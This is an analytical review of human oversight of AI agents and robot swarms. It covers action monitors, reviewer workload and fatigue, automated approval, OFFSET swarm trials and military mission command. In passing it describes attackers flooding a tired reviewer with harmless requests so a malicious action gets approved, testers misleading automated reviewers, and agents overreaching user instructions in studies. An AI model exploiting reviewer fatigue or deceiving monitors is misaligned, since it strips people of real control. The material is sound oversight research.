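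Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. In 120 runs that contained an attack, one agent carried out a forbidden action in 52 without the monitor and in 6 with it. For another agent, the number fell from 58 to 7. With the monitor, each agent completed only four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. The monitor clearly reduced forbidden actions, but both agents used small open models that are far behind current ones, so their error rates are little evidence of how often today's agents would fail.

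All of these tests involved one agent at a time, so we can only infer that the method would work for a group. In principle, a record of a file's ancestry can follow it between agents as well as between folders, provided the recorder covers every agent. When Hossain and colleagues gave the monitor only part of the record, it detected 63.8% of cumulative violations. It also blocked any action it could not classify, so the agent completed only 76.7% of its harmless tasks. Groups whose agents belong to different companies would probably often have incomplete records.

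### How many agents one person can serve

Suppose one person approves the actions of 50 agents, and each agent makes 6 requests an hour, for a total of 300. The median review time with the summary of consequences was 33.2 seconds, so each hour of the agents' work would require 300 × 33.2 = 9,960 seconds of review, or about 2.8 hours. At 16.3 seconds each with the conventional prompt, review would still take about 1.4 hours, and reviewers with that prompt approved more than half of the violations. Working without a break, one person could keep up with at most 18 agents with the summary and 36 with the conventional prompt.

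Six requests an hour is an assumption, and the median probably understates the workload if a few decisions take much longer than the rest. But people can decide much faster. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The 34 participants who had to approve every action spent 142 seconds on 18 requests, or about 8 seconds each. At that speed, 300 requests take 40 minutes. However, the agent sometimes went beyond what the user had asked for, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, and participants approved 96 of the 238 such requests. One person can therefore keep up with 50 agents, but perhaps only by approving many actions that go beyond what the user asked for.

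Agents that share a reviewer can also delay one another. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who is available only intermittently and answers at most one question per period. An agent that asks early can often continue with other parts of its task while it waits. But if it could have found the answer itself, its question may delay another agent's question that only the person can answer. Whether an agent should ask therefore depends on what the other agents need, which a rule tuned on a single agent will not take into account.

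An organisation can respond by treating review capacity as a fixed limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk, and measuring how long requests wait and how long reviewers spend on them. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. This seems right to the extent that approval gives reviewers real control, though it gives up some of the speed that makes large groups of agents attractive.

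Another option is to let people make decisions in advance, but this worked badly in Yan's study. A separate group of 35 participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but they stopped only 39.6% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 59.6% for people who approved everything individually. Once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules, the time saved was too small to be statistically reliable. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and when the agent asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved 133 of 199. It is unclear why they approved so many. They felt no less in control than the others did. Yan added some participants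 to this group after the random assignment, which makes the comparison between the groups less reliable.

### Reviewer fatigue

The capacity calculation treats the three-hundredth decision as equal to the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens if it is not. This is a computer simulation and not an experiment with people. It assumes that a reviewer who has already handled ℓ requests stops a dangerous action with probability

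r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes up to the 25th request and then loses two percentage points with each further one. Reliability is down to 50% after 50 requests and reaches its minimum of 20% after 65. The formula has no term for rest, so the reviewer never recovers.

In the simulation, a program gives each of 125 actions by a coding agent a risk score and passes those above a threshold to the reviewer. If the threshold is too high, the program itself lets dangerous actions through. If it is too low, the reviewer tires and lets them through. These are the results for three capacities:

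| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, reviewing everything is worse than reviewing less. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so the simulation is not evidence that they do. It does make clear that a request about a harmless action uses attention that a dangerous action may need later. An attacker can exploit this by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. If the reviewer has a capacity of 25 and the program passes 88% of routine actions on to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions are enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. In a large group of agents,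 this could happen without an attacker, because the other agents' routine requests would also tire the reviewer.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people and don't track the same people as they tired.

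The decline fits Turan's model, but the model assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, and Anthropic's fresh testers missed about five in six. Most of the failure was therefore present before fatigue set in. The testers had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to explain why an automated reviewer would replace most permission prompts by default. That reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, more than ordinary users would catch even if they were several times as careful as the testers.

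### From approving to interrupting

Users of Claude Code approve nearly every request. Anthropic first reported the rate as 93% and later as 97%. Most requests are harmless, so this does not by itself show that users are careless. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves an even larger share. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex, of which 720 would have needed a person's approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of these and rejected 7. After the rejections, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

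Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that the form of a request for approval matters. Rejecting a plan may often only mean asking for a better one, but it still requires reading the plan.

Constant requests can also drive people to give up approval altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with the word "python", which permits almost anything. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that gave them little information about its decisions and little control over them.

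Experienced users tend to approve fewer actions individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from start to stop.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action ("in the loop") to watching and stepping in ("on the loop"). It concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action.

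This reading is plausible, but the figures do not show that interruptions catch dangerous actions. People most often interrupted to give the agent technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic also points out that software is unusually easy to check, because one can run it and see whether it works. And a person can only interrupt an agent they are watching, and watching 50 agents is much harder than watching one.

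### Which actions a person should still approve

Requiring approval for each action is easiest to justify when the actions are rare, serious and irreversible. Once an agent has sent the invoices or a weapon has fired, it is too late to intervene, so someone has to judge the action beforehand. If such requests are rare, the person also has time to consider each one properly.

Irreversible actions do appear to be rare. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In OpenAI's sample, 7.2% of actions would have needed approval. If both proportions held for the 50 agents, limiting approval to irreversible actions would cut 300 requests an hour to about 33. The reviewer could then spend almost two minutes on each, more than three times the median time with the summary of consequences. The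 reduction is only a rough estimate, because the figures come from different products and an AI model estimated irreversibility, but it is large enough to make an otherwise impossible job feasible.

Companies that promote automated review accept that people should still approve some actions. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled their automated reviewer into approving commands it should have stopped. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the monitor block clear violations and a person decide the cases it classes as unknown, with the missing evidence shown on screen.

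Someone still has to pick out the serious actions, which is hard. Yan tested a language model that sorted software tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting. If a user had forbidden one kind of consequence, the model's errors would have let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in the role of reviewers with different attitudes to risk. It labeled 45 of them safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic role. An action's seriousness may also depend on what happened earlier, as it did with report.csv, so reviewers need a good record of earlier events even when they have few requests to review.

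A reviewer who sees few requests, nearly all of them harmless, may also stop expecting a bad one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends adding known errors to the requests and measuring how many the reviewers catch. This seems well worth doing, because it shows an organisation how far it can rely on its approvals and may help to keep reviewers alert.

Requiring approval only for serious actions does not prevent harm that builds up from minor ones. In Baum and colleagues' example, a sensible filter would have let every refusal of a meeting through without approval.

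## Supervising a swarm as one unit

A person who cannot approve every action can give instructions to the group as a whole and watch how it responds. The person's workload then depends on how many instructions the group needs, not on how many members it has. For example, an operator can draw a region on a map and have any number of robots search it, if the robots can divide up the area and avoid collisions themselves. But the operator does not decide what any particular robot does, and may not be able to predict what the swarm will do.

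### Four ways to steer a swarm

*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) surveys research on how people operate swarms and distinguishes four methods, all indirect. The operator changes something that the robots respond to, and the group's movement results from how they respond to it and to each other.

The simplest method is to switch behaviours. The operator picks one from a library, such as "disperse", "gather" or "flock", and every robot starts running that program. The robots deal with obstacles and neighbours themselves. The operator chooses the program, but the resulting pattern also depends on where the robots started and what is around them. Robots told to disperse may cover a building well from one set of starting positions and badly from another.

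An operator can also keep the same behaviour and change its parameters. In one model of animal groups, the members follow three rules much like those of Reynolds's boids, but each rule applies to neighbours in a different distance zone. The sizes of the zones affect whether the group mills about, circles in a ring or travels in one direction. No single parameter produces a ring, so the operator has to know which combination does. Designers usually set these values before deployment, and Kolling and colleagues found hardly any studies of operators who changed them while the swarm was running. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a similar but more intuitive method. The user draws on a touchscreen how the robots should be distributed over an area, each robot receives this target distribution, and the user watches the group converge on it.

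Directing a leader means driving one robot, or a few, and letting the others react. The operator's influence spreads from neighbour to neighbour, so it may weaken or arrive late. In one comparison, operators had better control when the other robots could recognise the leader and copy its heading. When the robots' sensors were very inaccurate, operators did better with a leader that the others could not recognise and that only shifted the average heading of its neighbours.

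Finally, the operator can alter the environment, usually by placing virtual markers in it. A beacon might make nearby robots start searching, and a virtual pheromone, modelled on the scent trails of ants, might attract robots until it fades. The robots keep following the same rules, and the effect depends on which of them sense the marker. Operators have steered up to 50,000 simulated robots with virtual pheromones. However, untrained operators did worse with beacons than when they chose the same behaviours directly.

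### How many robots one person can manage

If robots work independently, a simple formula known as fan-out estimates how many of them one person can manage:

N = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to attend to it. If NT is 90 seconds and IT is 10 seconds, the operator can attend to nine other robots before the first needs attention again. The formula gives 90/10 + 1 = 10 robots. An eleventh would have to wait, and its work would get worse in the meantime.

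This fails when the robots depend on one another. Kolling and colleagues give the example of an operator who controls several robots that push a box together, where moving one changes what all the others have to do. Suppose that the operator needs two extra seconds per interaction to check the effect on each of the other robots:

IT = 10 + 2(N − 1)

With ten robots, each interaction takes 28 seconds, and at that rate the operator can handle only 90/28 + 1 = 4.2 robots. The largest group the operator can keep up with is five. Even five may be too many, because correcting one robot can disturb others that the operator has just dealt with, which shortens their neglect time as well.

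A swarm avoids the problem if its members coordinate on their own. Giving a command then takes the operator the same work for a thousand robots as for ten. In practice, operators often split a swarm to do several jobs at once. If the parts don't interfere with each other, fan-out applies again, with N as the number of parts. If they do, the operator has the box-pushing problem on a larger scale.

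Estimates of how many robots one person can supervise vary widely. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, cite evidence that performance can drop substantially above about three robots, while field exercises have used around a hundred. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, consider a universal number impractical because the limit depends on the task, the interface and how the swarm behaves.

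### When waiting is better than intervening

The fan-out formula also assumes that a robot does worse the longer the operator leaves it alone. A swarm can do better for a while when left alone, because its members need time to settle after a command. A second command that comes too early can make things worse. Researchers call this neglect benevolence.

Suppose 40 drones are flocking north and the operator orders them to turn east. The order reaches 20 drones first. These turn while the other 20 continue north, and a gap opens. The swarm is now half fragmented, with only a few drones at the edges still within range of the other group. If the operator waits, these drones may pass on the change of course, and the flock may close up again. But if the operator sees the gap, assumes the turn has failed and orders the swarm north, the first 20 may turn back just as the others begin to turn east.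 The last links can then break, leaving two flocks that no longer respond to each other, even though no drone has malfunctioned and either command would have been fine by itself.

A swarm can sometimes do better when its operator waits before giving a command. In a simulated search for targets, operators who gave frequent commands did worse than those who let the swarm adjust between commands. This comparison is not conclusive, since operators may also give more commands because the swarm is already doing badly. But researchers have since proved that a later command can bring a swarm to its goal sooner in linear time-invariant systems, a standard class of mathematical models in which the response is proportional to the input and the rules do not change over time. According to Kolling and colleagues, participants in another experiment learned to approximate the best moment for a command. They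 seemed to find this easier with a display that used the swarm's control algorithm, because the best moment is hard to judge from the swarm's movement alone.

This complicates the idea of a person on the loop who steps in when something looks wrong, because a half-fragmented swarm looks wrong and stepping in may be a mistake. However, neglect benevolence is about how quickly a swarm settles into a pattern, not whether its behaviour is acceptable in the meantime. If some of the 20 drones still flying north are about to cross a border, the operator has to intervene before the flock closes up.

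### Reading the state of a swarm

An operator can't know whether to wait without understanding what the swarm is doing and what it will do next. People can learn this to some extent. In one experiment, participants saw simulated robots scattered among obstacles and had to pick the behaviour, dispersing or gathering, that would cover more of the area. They chose correctly about 60% of the time at first and 80% after 50 trials. Guessing would give 50%, so they began with little understanding.

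More data about individual robots does not necessarily help operators. Another experiment compared three displays for a foraging task. The first updated the position of one robot at a time, the second showed the swarm's estimated centre and average heading, and the third showed every robot. Operators did about as well with the centre and heading as with the display of every robot. Communication delays worsened performance, but a display that predicted the swarm's movement reduced the loss.

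Steane, Oakes and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, reviewed 55 papers on the human side of swarm control and found very little guidance for designers. In one of the larger studies they reviewed, 100 people evaluated two displays of 50 drones. Heat maps of where the drones were concentrated did better on usability and acceptance than a dot for each drone. But Hunt and colleagues note that operators often still need to see individual robots, for example to diagnose a fault.

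Hunt and colleagues also tested how well people keep track of individual drones by showing 34 participants seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to report its colour and rate their workload. Small changes in swarm size between clips had little effect on accuracy. After a small reduction, however, participants tended to find the task as hard as before or harder than usual for that size, as if the earlier effort had carried over. Accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight or more drones at once. The task is artificial, since software could usually report a missing drone, but the results suggest that an operator is likely to miss things just after reinforcements arrive or two groups merge.

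People may also judge a swarm more by how it looks than by how well it is doing its job, as they did in research that Steane and colleagues report. If wind pushes a swarm out of shape, the operator can lose trust in it and send an unnecessary command, even though the swarm may be working well. Where neglect benevolence applies, that command could cause the disorder the operator feared.

Simple displays did well in these experiments, which mostly scored tasks where the position of the group as a whole mattered. An operator can move a flock to a target knowing only its centre and average heading, but this information would not reveal that one drone was over a hospital. Even the best display for steering may therefore be inadequate for preventing harm.

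### One commander and a hundred robots

The best field evidence comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams sent swarms of small drones and ground robots into mock towns at army training sites to gather intelligence, find a target and secure it. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of one team's commanders during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

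Two people took turns as commander. The commander, who could not see the town directly, wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of it with the robots and their current tasks. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, as well as the noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined these into a workload score. Over 12 shifts, about 3% of usable scores (377 of 12,181) were 60 or more, which counted as overload.

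Some periods were more difficult than the average suggests. On the day official visitors came, the team wanted as many robots in the air and on the roads as possible. During the first 35 minutes, the commander deployed 74 physical robots, many more than once, and 16% of the scores were in overload. The longest unbroken overload, just over four minutes, came the next day, when the communications network kept failing and the commander was trying to get the system to accept commands. It had little to do with the size of the swarm.

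There are good reasons to doubt the 3%. An eye tracker did not fit with the headset, so the researchers could not measure visual workload and instead used an average from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. Watching was a large part of the job, so the figure is least reliable where overload was most likely. The noise meter also malfunctioned in every shift. Both commanders had helped develop the system, so the result is weak evidence of how an ordinary soldier or firefighter would cope.

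The count of a hundred robots includes simulated ones. On the main days of the exercise, the team had between 81 and 93 physical robots and added at least 30 simulated ones, which appeared the same way in the headset. On the visitors' day, the commander later deployed 103 different robots, a total that also included simulated ones. On another day, more than 100 robots had tasks at the same time, all of them simulated. Simulated robots carry out their tasks automatically and cannot block each other's way. The exercise makes it credible that one trained person can direct a fleet of about a hundred robots, but it is weaker evidence that one person can direct a hundred physical robots moving at once.

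The commander made only some of the decisions:

| Who or what | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Mission planners | Which tasks belonged to each phase of the mission |
| Commander | When to start each phase, which further tasks to issue and where, and when to stop or recall robots |
| Dispatcher (a central program) | Which robots took a task, unless the commander had picked them |
| Robots | Which route to take, how to avoid obstacles, when to return for a new battery, and how to respond to objects they recognised |
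| Other team members | Which plans and tasks the commander should issue, and whether people were at a safe distance |

Oregon State University quotes Adams, who works there, comparing the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments. The last row of the table shows that the commander had help. For example, a colleague told the commander over the radio which building to search, and others changed batteries and watched for danger on the ground. A second OFFSET team divided the work further. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a commander who set the objectives and revised the plan, and a separate operator who turned the plan into orders for the swarm. In these systems, one person can steer the swarm but needs other people to help run it.

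The exercise also left out the hardest moral judgement, whether a person is a fighter, which is the decision that advocates of meaningful human control care about most. Printed tags, similar to QR codes, marked objects as hostile fighters, non-combatants or explosives. A robot read the tag, looked up its meaning and responded accordingly.

The commanders' comments fit the fan-out calculation. Their workload depended on the number of robots again when they had to choose robots individually. One commander reported feeling "red lined" from having to keep doing this because the dispatcher's choices were unreliable. In one shift, the dispatcher gave tasks to both physical and simulated drones while people were working near the physical ones. The commander had to pick out the simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the crew.

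### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Since then, single-operator control has become a common selling point. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a demonstration video in which ten quadcopters send footage of snowy forests to operators on the ground. *Рои автономных дронов с ИИ способны в ближайшее время стать массовым оружием* (Карпенко, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Vesti that summarises reporting by The Times, says at least six European companies have tested systems in which one person controls 18 drones. American contractors have shown networks of more than 100, and the Pentagon is working on a "swarm of swarms" of up to 500.

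Other announcements give less detail. In Aviation Week, *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* covers flight trials of a French system for a single operator, and *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* covers a similar demonstration by an Israeli manufacturer. Sputnik, another Russian state source, reports in *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026) that in November 2026 the Pentagon announced software that lets one operator control a mixed group of unmanned vehicles in several domains.

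A test in Oklahoma by the American company Shield AI left the most to software. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), a Ukrainian article on the company's announcement, reports that people loaded only a general plan before take-off. During the flight, the software recalculated routes and reassigned targets among drones of two types without human intervention. In OFFSET, the dispatcher also chose which robot took a task, but a person had usually issued the task or started that phase of the plan.

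These reports show that the technology is spreading. None gives figures on workload, errors or how often a person noticed and corrected a problem, so they do not establish that the operators had much control. The number of drones per operator is easy to advertise, but it can rise simply because the operator decides less.

### Why testing each robot is not enough

Checking each member does not verify a swarm, as the boids showed, and even a group of two robots can fail. Suppose each robot drives towards its goal but stops if another robot is less than two metres ahead. Every robot passes its test, since it reaches its goal on a clear road and never hits anything. But if two of them meet head-on in a narrow corridor, both stop and never move again, so the group fails even though each robot still satisfies its specification.

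A similar problem arose in OFFSET when the commander launched many robots at once and large numbers of them blocked each other near the launch area. The robots first tried to find a way out by themselves. If that failed, the commander could "nudge" them. For example, a nudge made a drone climb before it planned a new route. These interventions contributed to the higher workload on the visitors' day.

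Testing every combination is not feasible either. If a robot has 10 possible states, a tester can check them all, but twenty such robots have 10²⁰ combined states, without counting terrain, weather or lost messages. Simulation can sample these combinations, but only to the extent that the simulator reproduces how real robots interfere with each other.

Formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of trial runs, can cover all the combinations in a model at once. Researchers have proved that robots following a certain rule will gather in one place even if the links between them change as they move. The proof assumes that the robots can obtain their neighbours' positions and that there are no obstacles, so it doesn't apply in a town full of walls and power lines, but engineers can see from it which assumptions they have to check. Formal work also supplies definitions to test against.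 One defines flocking by how evenly the members are spaced, how well their speeds match and whether the group is still connected. Testers can use it to measure whether a swarm has fragmented instead of judging by eye.

How a swarm is organised affects how well people can supervise it as one unit. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, argue that a central planner is easier to verify because engineers can make it give the same output for the same input. They conclude that missions in which failure would have severe consequences should use central control, with backup command nodes in case one is lost. Their comparison rests on qualitative ratings from the literature rather than a common test, and a backup node is of little use when an enemy jams every link. Still, the argument about predictability seems sound.

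### Formal rules combined with language models

Language models make it possible to instruct a swarm in ordinary words, but a model may propose steps in the wrong order or actions that no robot can perform. Chen and colleagues combined a language model with temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order in time, with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The system works in four steps:

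1. The designers write the goals and operating rules in temporal logic, and software converts them into an automaton, a map of which tasks may follow which.
2. The language model proposes detailed steps for each task, within the order that the automaton allows.
3. The operator checks the proposals, corrects them or chooses among alternatives.
4. A scheduling program assigns the steps to robots and revises the assignment as the situation changes.

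In their field test, the rules required the robots to rescue injured people first, then put out the large fires, then deal with the small fires and a leaking tank. The language model could suggest how to fight a fire, but it could not put firefighting ahead of the rescue. This ordering is a modest example of building a human reason into a swarm in a form that software can check.

Chen and colleagues simulated an accident at a chemical plant, with one operator supervising 40 robots. The system completed 96% of tasks, compared with 76% for the best alternative. When they removed the human check, the plan-quality score fell from 9.8 to 5.9 and the number of completed tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4. This is some of the clearest evidence that an operator's involvement can improve what a swarm does. The simulations used language models from about 2025, including GPT-5, so the difference may be smaller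 with current models.

The operator was busy, carrying out 140 actions on the interface in one 11-minute run, or one every 4.7 seconds, mostly to identify and confirm what the robots had found. In a separate study, 18 volunteers rated their workload 49% lower than when they planned everything by hand, although heart rate and skin measurements indicated a drop in stress of only about 11%. The field test used eight robots and three operators, each of whom intervened about 16 times in ten minutes. With fewer than three robots per person, the field test does not support the ratio of 40 robots to one operator.

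The logic can guarantee that rescue comes before firefighting, but not that the cameras have found every casualty or that a robot can lift one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume robots will carry out their assigned actions reliably. The proof covers only the plan, so engineers still have to test the swarm that carries it out.

### What operators can see, contest and override

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of the literature on drone swarms in disaster response, argues that people must be able to understand, contest and answer for what the system does, and that having a human in the loop is not enough to ensure this. Otherwise the operator risks becoming a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest to the system who takes the blame for a failure others caused.

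An incident during OFFSET supports the first part of this argument. On a very windy day, some of the older drones began to fall from the sky soon after launch. The commander was present and highly trained, and colleagues were asking for a recall. But the headset was not receiving data from the drones, and the commander could not order a recall until the connection returned several minutes later. During that time the swarm had a human on the loop by any formal definition, but the human's presence made no difference.

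Earlier design choices affect what operators can see. Longo points out that an interface may highlight survivors' body heat while smoothing uncertain areas into a single score. An operator who sends help to the brightest spots has followed the evidence on the screen, but people the sensors detect poorly may get no help. Longo recommends that displays show conflicting data and the limits of the system's confidence. This would make it easier to notice what the swarm has missed, but it would also add to operators' workload, and the experiments with simple displays suggest that they would not always steer better.

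Contesting a decision also adds to an operator's workload. The OFFSET commander was free to reject the dispatcher's choice of robots, but doing so repeatedly led to overload. Chen and colleagues' interface made disagreement easier by offering alternative plans before the robots started. An organisation that wants its operators to question the system should therefore measure how long it takes them to do so, as well as giving them permission.

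Overriding is the most complicated of the three because of neglect benevolence. An operator who can redirect the swarm at any time but cannot predict the effect may do more damage than one who does nothing. To have control in this sense, the operator must know how the swarm will respond and have a working command link.

How far a swarm can meet these demands also depends on how it is organised. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich think that approving decisions is virtually impossible in a decentralised swarm and that live supervision is unsuitable, because operators cannot follow or influence so many local interactions in real time. They think operators can still set limits beforehand, and review the results afterwards to change the rules for next time. This may be too pessimistic, since operators have steered decentralised swarms in simulation, but the strongest field evidence does not contradict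 it. The OFFSET team's robots chose their own routes, but a central dispatcher passed on their tasks, so the team's success does not show whether one person could supervise a hundred robots with no central planner.

Human presence is therefore clearly not sufficient for meaningful human control, and Longo's claim seems right on that point. It is less certain that seeing, contesting and overriding are enough. The experiments measured things such as coverage, completed tasks and workload, but they did not test whether an operator busy steering a swarm would notice a civilian in the wrong place and act in time.

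## Commanding by intent and by limits

An operator may overlook a civilian, and a jammed link can prevent any intervention. Control then depends on what people decided before the launch. Armies have long had this problem with human subordinates, who act out of sight and often out of contact. They responded by telling subordinates the purpose of a mission and letting them choose the means, an approach the US Army calls mission command.

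### How mission command works

The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) traces the approach to Prussia, whose army reformed after Napoleon defeated it at Jena. The reformers noticed that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, believed that detailed plans lose their value once the main armies meet, so commanders should give only the most essential orders and leave tactical details to the people on the spot. The Germans called this *Auftragstaktik* ("mission tactics") and wrote it into their regulations in 1888. Moltke also warned that commanders who constantly intervene do other people's work, make them less effective, and take on more than they can manage. The same warning applies to a person who tries to approve every action of fifty agents.

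The central element is the commander's intent, a statement of the operation's purpose and of the situation that should exist when it ends. Commanders write it themselves. It should be no longer than a brief paragraph, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. It may list key tasks, which the force must do as a whole and which no single unit is responsible for.

A mission order tells each subordinate what to achieve and why, but not how. In April 1864, Ulysses Grant ordered William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army, get as far into enemy country as possible, and damage the enemy's war resources. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see a plan soon. Sherman replied within a week, promising among other things to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant. The reply let Grant check that Sherman had understood the purpose before anyone marched.

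Subordinates also have a duty that the Army calls disciplined initiative. They follow their orders until the orders no longer fit the situation, then act on their own to achieve their commander's intent and report when they can. Before departing from the plan, they should consider whether doing so serves the intent and whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the wider operation. If they have time, they should consult their commander first. If they are in doubt and the opportunity is about to pass, they should act within the intent.

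The Army's example is the airborne assault on Sicily in July 1943, when strong winds scattered American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy forces were nearby, cut communication lines and set up roadblocks. The defenders assumed there was a strong force at every point of attack, and the highest German estimates were ten times the real number of attackers. Nobody had planned this overall effect. It came from many separate local decisions, which added up to something useful because every group knew what the landing was for.

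Mission command requires trust and shared understanding, which soldiers build through training together, a common doctrine and frank discussion. The Army warns that shared understanding is perishable. Commanders are also supposed to vary how much freedom they give a unit based on the risk, how well trained the unit is, how far they trust it, and how much legal and ethical ambiguity the situation involves. They keep some decisions for themselves, and they remain responsible for what their subordinates do with delegated authority.

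Practice falls short of this. General Townsend, who led the U.S. Army's training and doctrine command, admitted in the Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". A fair comparison would therefore be between machines and actual soldiers, including those whose commanders preach initiative and then micromanage.

### One air strike, step by step

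Control over targets was also spread among many people well before autonomous weapons. Merel Ekelhof, who studies how armed forces choose targets, thinks the debate has neglected this. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she complains that meaningful human control quickly gained support although nobody knows what it is. Her earlier article for the International Committee of the Red Cross, *Autonomous weapons* (2018), looks at what people do in a routine mission, in which an F-16 pilot bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The mission is an illustration, but it draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners.

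| Stage | What the pilot does | What others, or the equipment, do |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Studies the target package | Staff have described the target, estimated the collateral damage, and recommended weapons and aim points |
| Find | Flies towards the target area | The aircraft holds the coordinates |
| Fix | Usually cannot confirm the target by eye | Staff approved the target before take-off |
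| Track | Continues to fly there | Nothing, since the compound does not move |
| Target | Loads the coordinates | Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already vetted the target |
| Engage | Presses the release switch | A computer suggests the moment, and the bomb steers itself by satellite |
| Assess | Reports on the strike | Others may have to collect further information about the damage |

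The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or analyses the law. One could say that the pilot lacks meaningful control by Article 36's standard, under which pressing a button at a computer's prompt is not enough. One could also say that the pilot has it, because the pilot knows what the target is and expects a particular effect. Ekelhof thinks we should instead ask how the whole organisation controls its critical decisions, because control is distributed over many people who act at different times, some before anyone has chosen a weapon.

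We find this persuasive as a description. It also makes the tracing condition easier to meet, since several people in the chain may have understood what they were doing and that they would answer for it. But distributed control has a weakness even when all the members are human. The pilot relies on the staff's work and cannot check it in such weather, so a pilot who does everything correctly can still bomb the wrong building if the coordinates are wrong.

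The example is also favourable, with a fixed target, time to plan and a low risk to civilians. When targets appear at short notice, the pilot may take off knowing only where to fly and when. The pilot then receives the rest by radio, in as little detail as possible, and may not even learn the type of target.

Autonomy still changes how targets are chosen. According to an ICRC statement quoted in Defence in Depth's *Autonomous Weapons and the Epistemology of Targeting* (2018), a person using an ordinary weapon chooses a specific target or group of targets. An autonomous weapon receives a "signature", or technical description of a target, along with an area and period in which to operate, and it starts the attack itself. Somebody had chosen the compound in the F-16 mission, but people who use a signature choose only a kind of object, and the machine determines which objects match.

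Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that autonomous weapons can be lawful in many situations if the state follows steps like NATO's and people keep making the critical decisions about when and how to use the weapon. This seems right to us if those people can predict fairly well what the weapon will find in the area. If they cannot, careful planning before the launch gives them little idea of what it will hit.

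### What machines can and cannot take from an order

A commander can give machines much of a mission order: the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. People can use the mission's purpose to choose these limits and to judge the result afterwards, but the machines may not understand that purpose.

Suppose the purpose is to stop rocket launchers from shelling a river crossing while civilians leave a town. A launcher whose crew has abandoned it still matches the target type, but destroying it no longer serves the purpose. A soldier would probably realise this, but a drone with only a list of target types would attack.

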